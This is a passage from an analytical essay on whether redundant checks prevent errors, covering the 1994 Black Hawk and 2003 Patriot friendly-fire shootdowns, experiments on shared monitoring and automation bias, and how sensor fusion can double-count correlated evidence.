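The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, and the wingman for two or three seconds from further away. The leader told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on small wings, which from above resembled the weapon mounts on a Hind. Leveson and colleagues note that the pilots had trained on photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, none of which showed these tanks. Since both men had the same gap in their training, the wingman was likely to make the same mistake even if he looked carefully.

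The leader asked the wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he had seen two helicopters. The investigation board thought the leader could reasonably have taken this as confirmation. Another officer, who investigated criminal charges against the wingman, concluded that the leader had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, and that this relieved the wingman of the duty to make his own identification. On either view, only the leader had identified the helicopters as Hinds.

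The wingman told GAO that in hindsight the pilots should have flown past the helicopters again, and the operation's mission director said they had time to leave Iraq, refuel and return before the slow helicopters could escape. The task force commander thought the pilots hurried because of rivalry. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. If he was right, the pilots fired quickly out of rivalry rather than because they trusted the other safeguards, and they may have avoided consulting their commanders because that would have taken time. This is a different problem from overcompensation, and more checkers would have made it worse if each one had added to the delay the pilots wanted to avoid.

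### Snook's and Leveson's explanations

In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook looked for causes of the shootdown at several levels, from the individual pilots to the whole organisation. He explained the AWACS crew's silence partly by diffusion of responsibility, or shirking, since several people could have warned the pilots. He also described "practical drift", in which each unit gradually replaces the written rules with habits that suit its own work. These habits cause no trouble until two units have to act together and each expects the other to follow the rules.

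Drift can go unnoticed for years. The operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. Like the record of the nuclear warning systems, this was weak evidence of safety. An operation that averaged one major accident every 1,000 days would still have a 37% chance of going 1,000 days without one.

Leveson and colleagues agree that procedures drifted, but they treat the shootdown as a failure of control. In their model, each level of an organisation has to enforce safety limits on the level below, which requires clear authority, an accurate picture of what is happening and feedback when something changes. The Army's helicopters and the Air Force's fighters had separate chains of command that met only near the top. After the operation's mission changed in September 1991, the post responsible for coordinating the two disappeared, and nothing replaced it. By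 April 1994, nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

The two accounts differ on why nobody handed the helicopters to the controller responsible for aircraft inside the zone. Snook points to a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. Their argument is stronger, because a terminal fault that day cannot explain what crews were already in the habit of doing. They accept that controllers sitting together might have talked about the helicopters, but nobody could depend on that.

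The larger disagreement depends on what the controllers knew. People shirk when they know enough to act but leave it to others. The enroute controller knew about the helicopters but thought they were near the border. The F-15 pilots knew exactly where the targets were but not that friendly helicopters were in the zone. The controller and the pilots needed each other's information more than a stronger sense of duty, which favours Leveson's explanation. However, the AWACS was receiving friendly signals from the area of the F-15s' contacts, and a controller who believed that identifying them was his job alone might have looked more closely.

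The testimony cannot show how much each explanation contributed. The surveillance staff and the other controllers each said that identifying aircraft in the zone was the other group's duty, but all of them were speaking under the threat of prosecution. Air Force rules made the surveillance staff responsible for tracking unknown aircraft throughout the zone. The pilots' accounts also changed between the day of the shootdown and their official interviews about a week later.

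The changes made after the shootdown addressed both explanations. Commanders defined the AWACS crew's duties more clearly, which made it harder to leave them to someone else. They also put helicopter flight times in the daily order, installed compatible radios and painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades. Before entering the zone, every aircrew now had to confirm by radio that its Mode IV transponder was working, so that any failure would be found before a fighter pilot relied on it. Most of these changes gave the existing checkers better information instead of adding new checkers.

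### Experiments on shared monitoring

A laboratory can separate shirking from poor information by giving people who work alone and people who work in pairs the same displays. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had people do several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some were solely responsible for the checks, and others shared them with a partner. Those with a partner checked the automation less often, and the pairs did not detect more of its failures than people working alone. The models of shirking among guards predict this result even when nobody lacks information, as was the case here.

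In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. They asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot performed well for most of the session and then began to miss defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these defects, while those following the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on the task and searched about as much of each board. Those following the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention, which a supervisor watching them would not have noticed.

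Despite this result, the robot may still have improved inspection overall. Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of defects, and following a robot reduces that by a fifth, to 64%. If the robot finds 90% of defects and the person finds 64% of the rest, together they find 96.4%. The pair does worse than the person alone only if the robot finds fewer than about 44%. The danger is greatest when the robot finds far fewer defects than people believe, or when it misses the most harmful ones.

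*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with students working alone on a simulated flight task that included an automated aid. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report, and as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training people about this bias made them less likely to follow contradicted advice, but no less likely to miss events. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) tested professional pilots and also found no significant benefit from a second crew member. The reason may be that crew members relied on the same information, more than that they left the checking to each other. Two attentive pilots can make the same error if both believe the same faulty display.

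A second checker can help when the task is a definite step instead of a long watch. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018), 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient in a scenario with two planted errors, a wrong dose for the patient's weight and a wrong vial. Nurses caught the wrong dose 9% of the time with a single check and 33% with a double check. For the wrong vial, the rates were 54% and 100%.

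The pairs did better than two independent checks at the single-check rates, which would have caught about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong vials. The trial was small, and chance may account for some of the difference. But the nurses also had advantages that Cymek's participants lacked. Each had to carry out a specific check at a specific moment, and her partner could see whether she had done it. Even so, two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose, which they could detect only by redoing the calculation.

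## Overlapping radars and checks in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system mistook friendly aircraft for missiles on radar, whereas the F-15 pilots of 1994 had mistaken friendly helicopters for enemy ones by eye. On 23 March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and on 2 April Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The battery that hit the Tornado had poor links to anyone who could have corrected it. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre wrongly agreed that they were tracking a missile.

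### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer helps the crew decide which are threats. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), describes how much of this work the crew can hand over to the computer. Either the crew or the computer can label each tracked object as friend, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, radio emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. In semiautomatic engagement, the computer ranks the threats but a person orders the launch. In automatic engagement, the system fires unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

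The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains that the Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. To avoid being shot down, friendly aircraft relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), agreed routes and heights, the computer's classification rules, higher headquarters and the crew's own judgement.

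The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the computers had mislabelled one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, crews would have seen about eight false missiles, almost as many as the real ones.

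About 60 batteries were in the region, and the Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Each additional battery within range of an aircraft added another chance of mislabelling it, and any one of them could fire in self-defence. Overlapping coverage therefore followed the "either" rule and raised the risk of a mistaken shot, even if the radars did not interfere with one another.

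In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover. Some accounts count this as one of three attacks on friendly aircraft in twelve Patriot engagements, but the Patriot did not fire, so two in eleven is a fairer count.

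### The Tornado on 23 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

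| Check | What went wrong | Link to another check |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power | Its silence also made the missile classification more likely |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | Absent, because the battery had not loaded the codes | Perhaps the same missing communications equipment that cut off headquarters |
| Computer classification | The criteria were too broad | Used the missing IFF reply as evidence |
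| Routes and heights | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' arcs of fire | Mostly a separate failure |
| Higher headquarters | Largely absent, reached only by relay through another battery | Missing communications equipment |
| Crew's judgement | Training taught them to react quickly and trust the system | Relied on the classification and lacked a wider view |

The Tornado's silent transponder affected more than one check, because the computer used the lack of a reply when it classified the aircraft as a missile. A crew member who saw both the missile symbol and the missing reply might have thought he had two independent pieces of evidence, but the symbol already reflected the missing reply. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

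The fault was also hidden. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator later checked that the switches were in the right position. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault, though it may not have tested this one. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during its mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to use the special procedure for returning without IFF.

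Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have saved the aircraft, because a power failure could have disabled both modes. A second mode helps if the first has a wrong code, but it gives little protection against a loss of power when both share a supply. The inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, perhaps because it could not establish exactly which fault had occurred.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In this case the remedy was more redundancy, using information that did not come from the battery's radar or the aircraft's IFF.

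If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms, and waiting is dangerous if the target is a real missile.

The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and finds that the Patriot crew followed existing rules. The British inquiry agreed about the transponder and the rules, but five of its eight contributory factors concerned the Patriot and its operation. Early press reports that the Tornado had missed its cleared zone are hard to reconcile with the inquiry's finding that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights for its return.

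### The F/A-18 on 2 April

The second shootdown is harder to reconstruct. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of its investigation. Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 was one of two near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery identified it as an Iraqi missile and told the Information Coordination Center, the headquarters directing air defence, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft, also mistook it for a missile, and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting.

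According to the summary, the matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that they had found the same hostile missile. The command centre ordered the launch of two Patriots.

This is the clearest evidence in either case that additional checkers made people more confident in a mistake. The second battery was also a Patriot, so a software flaw or interference around both radars could have caused the same error in both. Unlike the headquarters in the Tornado case, the command centre was in contact with the batteries, but the published account does not mention it having any other kind of evidence that could have contradicted them.

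The classification, the headquarters and the crews all failed together. The published accounts do not establish why IFF failed to protect White, or whether routes and heights played a part. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of an NBC report, says that soldiers broke standard launch procedures but gives no details. The Defense Science Board warned that the data on these incidents were often too sparse to identify exact causes.

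### Whether overlapping radars created the false missile

A second battery that makes the same mistake as the first gives false reassurance. An extra radar can also create the error, if the two radars together produce a missile track that neither would have produced alone. In *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, Jeffrey Ding says this happened to the F/A-18. He writes that when Patriot radars were close together and following the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory, or "ghost track".

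Such an effect is physically plausible. A radar calculates an object's distance from the delay between its pulse and the echo, so a signal from another radar can in principle look like an echo from an object that is not there. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* recounts how Patriots fired at phantom targets in the 1991 Gulf War. An Army official later blamed electronic noise from American systems.

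Patriot crews in 2003 also saw false missile tracks, which appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to the television reporter Robert Riggs in *"HUNDREDS" OF PATRIOT FALSE ALARMS* (2004). Soldiers tried to check the tracks by calling other batteries on malfunctioning mobile phones. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Riggs, who travelled with a battery, says some of the "missiles" did not exist and others were mislabelled friendly aircraft. Radar interference might explain the nonexistent missiles, but a bad classification rule could mislabel aircraft even with only one radar.

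The published official accounts do not attribute the F/A-18's false track to overlapping Patriot radars. Central Command's summary does not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile, and the Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention overlapping radars, though its full report is classified. The closest official statement is from the Army command that ran the Patriots. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* reports that the command believed interference among the many electronic systems on the battlefield could have contributed to the shooting down of a US fighter. That explanation covers far more equipment than a pair of Patriot radars.

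The order of events also does not quite fit the simplest version of Ding's explanation. In Central Command's account, the first battery had already reported a missile when the second detected the aircraft. Interference is still possible, because the second radar may have been transmitting all along or a third may have been involved. Recordings of the raw radar signals could show whether the false track depended on another radar, but without them the most direct test of Sagan's argument in this case remains unsettled.

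There is better evidence that having many batteries can disrupt IFF. According to an Army briefing on lessons from the war, described in Government Executive, aircraft transponders jammed in earlier tests and exercises because they received too many electronic requests. Each battery's query is a sensible check, but together the queries can prevent the aircraft from answering any of them. The briefing does not attribute either shootdown to this problem, but it shows how adding checkers can disable the check even when nobody shirks or trusts a machine too much.

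### Bad software or too much trust

Ding traces the shootdowns mainly to how the Pentagon was buying software long before the war. Under the waterfall model, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, won a contract in 1985 to modernise the missile system's software and, according to Ding, followed the waterfall model.

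He relies heavily on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of how people work with the Patriot. Hawley recalled testing an early control interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. After the shootdowns, Hawley's laboratory began a project on the vigilance of Patriot operators, then widened it into a review of 20 years of the system's development and warned against blaming the crews too much.

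Ding's strongest evidence concerns the Tornado. Testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor covered it in operators' training. The British inquiry thought the classification criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, not on missiles from around the world. Every battery running the same software would have had the same flaw.

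Buying software differently would probably have reduced such mistakes, but it would not have delivered the battery's missing communications equipment or restored power to the Tornado's transponder. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares also spread the blame more widely than Ding does, to trainers and unit commanders as well as designers and testers. As a contrasting case, Ding describes scheduling software that the Air Force developed with constant feedback from users and its engineers repaired within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The example is encouraging, but that software planned airlifts and did not have to distinguish friendly aircraft from missiles.

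Ding also doubts that more experienced crews could have done much, because they had so little time and information. The British finding that a short delay would probably have corrected the classification counts against this, as does Riggs's reporting. If ghost tracks really appeared hundreds of times and Patriots fired on friendly aircraft only twice, people or procedures must have screened out almost all of them.

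Kahn and colleagues emphasise organisation more. They compare the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, which offers much the same choice between manual and automatic operation. The Army's doctrine favoured automatic operation, and its training emphasised rote drills. This led to automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and a person gave the required approval to launch. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify a track, and the Navy teaches them that the equipment can fail.

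The comparison is useful because the two systems are so similar, but it doesn't show which approach is safer. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of people under stress failing to use correct information from a machine. A 1991 manual they quote shows a weakness in the Navy's more sceptical training. It warns that IFF may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look, but tells sailors to assume the aircraft is hostile if time is short and no correct reply comes.

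Ding describes how a second ship's tracking may have led to the Vincennes crew's mistake. USS Sides, another American warship, was tracking the same airliner under a different number. The Aegis system may have merged the two records, kept the number from Sides, and reassigned the Vincennes's number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked about their original number, they would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending. Several sailors could then have agreed because they had all looked up the wrong aircraft.

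If this reconstruction is right, the second ship's tracking led to an error that one ship alone would not have made. Neither radar gave a false reading, but the two ships' records were combined without clearly telling the crew that a number had changed. Other explanations are possible. For example, sailors may have read the airliner's shrinking distance as a falling altitude. An engineer on the project had argued years earlier for a display showing how fast altitude was changing. Without one, sailors had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper.

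### What changed after 2003

The remedies addressed the Tornado's problems more directly than the F/A-18's. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The first recommendation resembles the radio check that commanders introduced over northern Iraq after the 1994 shootdown. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

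The Defense Science Board wanted the United States to repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors and give Patriot crews more control. It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed Mode 4 even though exercises had repeatedly exposed its weakness. It also found that Patriots, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks nearly as well as people assumed, and that a Patriot battery could be very much alone on the battlefield. The Army briefing also urged commanders to avoid letting batteries operate autonomously.

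The U.S. Army's December 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, listed two main improvements. Satellite radio now connected battalion command posts to the higher headquarters with authority over identification and engagement. New software improved the identification, classification and correlation of airborne objects. Correlation means determining whether reports from different radars concern the same object. Better correlation would help with confused tracks from overlapping radars, but the Army did not say that such a fault had caused the F/A-18's loss.

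Better connections would have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado. In a case like the F/A-18, they could help by linking a Patriot to an AWACS crew that has followed the aircraft since take-off and has information that can contradict the Patriot's. A connection to another Patriot with the same software may only repeat the mistake faster.

### USS Gettysburg and later cases

On 22 December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft. The ship was escorting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea during operations against the Houthi movement in Yemen. According to The Washington Times (2025), it mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier for an incoming missile and launched two missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports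 that the ship destroyed one aircraft and narrowly missed a second, without major injuries. The ship endangered two aircraft in the same wave, which suggests a lasting problem with identification rather than one stray reading.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* says the investigation found that the Gettysburg had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group. A press report on Ubiratã Online adds that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain it. That team was supposed to be the human backup that Aegis depends on. Its failure is evidence against the idea that a larger, more sceptical crew is enough to prevent friendly fire, but it does not show that a Patriot-style crew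 would have done better.

The same report mentions an earlier mistake in the Red Sea in February 2024, when a German warship fired at an American drone. The missiles missed because the ship's radar had malfunctioned. The malfunction prevented harm only by chance, so it does not count as a safeguard.

The most recent case is harder to use as evidence. On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM announced that a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait had involved three US F-15s and that the pilots were safe. A shared cause is worth investigating because three aircraft were involved, but that number is not enough to determine whether any shared cause lay in the sensors, the procedures or a single operator's decision.

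## Combining several sensors with machine learning

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could have counted the aircraft's missing IFF (identification friend or foe) reply twice, because the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the aircraft as a missile. Sensor fusion, which combines the reports of several sensors into one estimate or classification, can also count the same evidence twice, but it does so inside the software, where no crew member can notice.

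Engineers increasingly combine sensor data with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Cummings (2026) writes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* that most AI in weapons still follows rules, but that armed forces are making significant efforts to add neural networks. Armed forces share little about how their systems fail, so most of the public evidence comes from robots and driverless cars, many of which combine cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

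### Raw data, features and decisions

Armed forces want to combine sensors because each kind has weaknesses. Radar measures distance well in darkness and cloud but shows little of an object's shape. An infrared camera shows shape and direction but works badly in fog. Together they might find a target that neither would find alone, reject a false alarm that only one raised, or keep following a target after an enemy jams the radar. The first two aims conflict, because software that acts on a faint signal from either sensor finds more targets but also raises more false alarms than software that waits for a signal from both.

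Engineers can combine sensor data at three stages. Raw-data fusion merges the measurements before any software detects objects, for example by attaching a LiDAR distance to each point in a camera image. In feature fusion, a neural network first turns each sensor's data into features, which are numerical descriptions of edges, shapes or movement, and then combines them. In decision fusion, each sensor has its own detector, which produces a result such as "truck, 80% likely", and a rule or another network combines the results.

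Early fusion, which combines raw data or features, preserves weak evidence that decision fusion can lose. Suppose the radar data and the infrared data each favour a real target by four to one, but each detector reports a target only at ten to one or higher. Neither detector reports, so decision fusion has nothing to combine. Early fusion could multiply the two ratios to get sixteen to one, provided that the errors are independent.

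The disadvantage is that all the sensors then depend on one network, so a flaw in it affects everything they measure. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out that engineers can test such a network only as a whole, whereas they can test separate detectors one by one if the detectors fail independently. Decision fusion also lets an operator see when the sensors disagree. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could reject NORAD's false warning partly because the satellite data reached them separately. If a network had merged the two streams first, the officers might have seen only a single warning of moderate confidence.

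### Counting the same evidence twice

The central error in sensor fusion is to treat several reports as independent when they share a source. Suppose 1% of the contacts in some area are hostile, so the odds that any one of them is hostile are 1 to 99. Three reports arrive about one contact, and each is ten times as likely if the contact is hostile as if it is harmless. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by ten, which gives 1,000 to 99, or a 91% chance that the contact is hostile. If all three repeat one source, they should count as one report, and the chance is only 9%.

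| Where the three reports come from | Odds that the contact is hostile | Chance that it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| Two independent sources, one of them repeated | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| One source, reported three times | 10 to 99 | 9% |

Software that treats the reports as independent displays 91% in all three cases. If the reports were copies and a commander fired on every contact rated 91%, about ten of every eleven targets would be harmless.

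Good sensors should agree about a real target, so agreement alone does not mean that their reports are copies. The danger is that they may also agree when they are wrong, because three aircraft passed on the same radar track, for example, or three networks learned from the same mislabelled photographs. The Patriot operators who grew more confident as matching reports came in over Karbala had no number like this on their screens, but their reasoning had the same weakness.

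### Measurements with a shared error

The same problem affects estimates of position. Engineers measure the uncertainty of an estimate by its variance, the average squared error. If two measurements each have a variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 2*r*)/4, or (1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore reduces the variance to 0.5 if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 1 if they are identical. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) warns that errors are routinely not independent in groups of robots that observe a shared world, which is where engineers most want to combine estimates.

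At a correlation of 0.8, the average of two measurements has 90% of the variance of a single one, but software that assumes independence calculates 50%. If each sensor is typically wrong by 100 metres, the average is typically wrong by 95 metres, while the system reports 71. Suppose a commander keeps friendly troops about 141 metres from a target, twice the reported error. If errors follow a bell curve, he expects the position to be wrong by more than that about 5% of the time, but it will actually happen about 14% of the time.

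In this example the second sensor still improves the estimate slightly, and only the stated confidence is dangerous. With sensors of unequal quality, fusion can make the estimate itself worse. Suppose the second sensor is typically wrong by 200 metres, so its variance is four times the first sensor's. Standard fusion gives the better sensor four-fifths of the weight and the worse one a fifth. If the errors are independent, the combined error falls to 89 metres. If their correlation is 0.8, the combined error rises to 115 metres, worse than the better sensor alone, but the system still reports 89. Fusion makes the estimate worse whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.31. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) correctly notes that even a noisier additional sensor can help a little, by revealing something the first cannot measure or by exposing a fault. However, it improves the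 position estimate only if the software accounts roughly correctly for how the errors are related.

Independent sensors can become dependent when they communicate. Suppose a ship and an aircraft measure a target's position independently, each with a typical error of 100 metres. The ship sends its estimate to the aircraft, which averages the two and reduces the error to 71 metres. The aircraft then sends the result back, and the ship combines it with its own original measurement as if it were new. The ship now reports an error of 58 metres, but the true error has grown to 75 metres because the ship's measurement has too much weight. Further exchanges would keep shrinking the reported error even though nobody had measured anything new.

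A system can avoid counting the same measurement twice by labelling every measurement with its origin. According to Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, that quickly becomes impossible in large networks where many vehicles and stations process data locally and exchange the results. They explain that designers accept this difficulty because sending all the raw measurements to one centre would permit the best possible estimate but make the whole network depend on that centre. The redundancy that protects the network against losing a centre therefore also causes the double counting.

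### Covariance intersection and its cost

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a remedy in the 1990s. Ordinary fusion takes the inverse of each variance as the amount of information in an estimate, and adds the two amounts in full:

1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂

Their method, covariance intersection, gives the two amounts weights that add up to one:

1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the variances of the two estimates, *P* is the variance reported for the combination, and *w* is a number from 0 to 1 chosen to minimize the reported uncertainty. For positions in two or three dimensions, covariance matrices, which describe the uncertainty in every direction, replace the single variances. Forsling and colleagues stress that the method guarantees the reported uncertainty is never smaller than the true one, whatever the correlation, as long as the uncertainty of neither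 original estimate was understated.

The drawback is that the method often shows no gain from a second sensor. Two equally uncertain estimates of a single quantity give 1/*P* = 1, so the calculated variance remains 1 even if the estimates are independent and the true variance is 0.5. If the variances are 1 and 4, the method gives the worse sensor no weight. Leaving it out avoids the 115-metre error in the example above, but also gives up the improvement to 89 metres that independent sensors would have brought.

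Covariance intersection works much better when the sensors are weak in different directions. Suppose a radar has a variance of 1 in distance and 9 across the line of sight, and a camera has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined variance is 1.8 in both directions, compared with 9 in each sensor's weak direction. Ordinary fusion would report 0.9, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Covariance intersection therefore still benefits from sensors chosen for diversity, but not from duplicates of one sensor.

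*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that when nothing is known about the correlation between two estimates, no method of combining them can give a tighter guaranteed error bound than covariance intersection. The proof does not extend to three or more estimates. In practice, engineers usually know something about the correlation, such as that two trackers rely on the same map. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as mature, and fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research.

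Engineers can apply the same caution to labels such as "hostile" by giving the three reports in the earlier example weights that add up to one. The reports then count together as a single ten-to-one report, and the system displays a 9% chance that the target is hostile. That figure is correct if the reports are copies, but if they are independent the true chance is 91%, and a crew that trusts the display may let a real missile through. The cautious rule is probably right for a commander choosing targets far from any friendly troops. It is riskier for a ship under attack, so the ship's designers have to find out how dependent the sensors are.

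### How often neural networks err together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured this dependence in small neural networks that classified images. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects, then calculated the correlation between the two networks' errors, where 0 means no association and 1 means both networks fail on exactly the same images. Networks trained on the same images had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate sets of images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66. Giving the two networks different architectures made almost no difference.

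Training the networks on separate data made their errors less correlated, but it also made the networks less accurate, so the pair was no safer. Judging by the published averages, both networks misread the same letter about 6.5% of the time whether they were trained on shared or separate data. On the object images, both failed about 22% of the time with shared data and 26% with separate data.

The researchers also tried to train networks to make different mistakes. A mild penalty for failing together lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A heavy penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but mainly by making the networks less accurate. Their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

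Different inputs helped much more than different training. In another experiment, five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. Individually, the networks were right about 75% of the time, and adding up their estimated probabilities raised this to 89%. Combining five networks that read the same letter images raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%. A majority vote of the five views was right 82% of the time, compared with the 90% that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated for independent networks, so even here redundancy helped less than the standard formula predicts.

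These were simple images, and the views stood in for different sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the figures do not apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar, whose physical differences might make their errors less alike. But even a small correlation between errors can matter. If two detectors each miss a fraction *p* of real threats, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same threat with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The table uses *p* = 0.001, or one missed threat in 1,000 for each detector.

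| Correlation between errors | Threats both miss, per million | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times fewer |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times fewer |
| 0.25 | 251 | 4 times fewer |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1.7 times fewer |

The second detector reduces misses at every level of correlation in the table. But at a correlation of 0.25, a designer who assumed the detectors were independent would underestimate the misses by a factor of 251, and might remove another safeguard as a result.

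Proving that the correlation between systems' errors is low is as hard as proving reliability directly, a problem Downer raised about aircraft. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show that a car's vision system is much safer than a human driver. With two independent systems, about 52 million would be enough. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.01, the number would rise to about 37 billion, and confirming that the correlation was low enough to ignore would take roughly as much data as testing a single system.

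Agreement between networks deserves particular suspicion when both are confident. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by the networks' confidence, the error correlation was close to 1 for the most confident answers and between 0.23 and 0.45 for the least confident. The confident group probably contained few errors, and many of those could have come from a few ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. Even so, when two networks both give 99% confidence, the second may add little evidence to the first.

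### Misleading the sensors of driverless cars

Security researchers have tested whether fusion protects driverless cars against deliberate deception. Their experiments show whether an added sensor protects a system or gives an attacker another way in. They don't measure how often fusion fails in ordinary driving, because the researchers searched for inputs that would make it fail.

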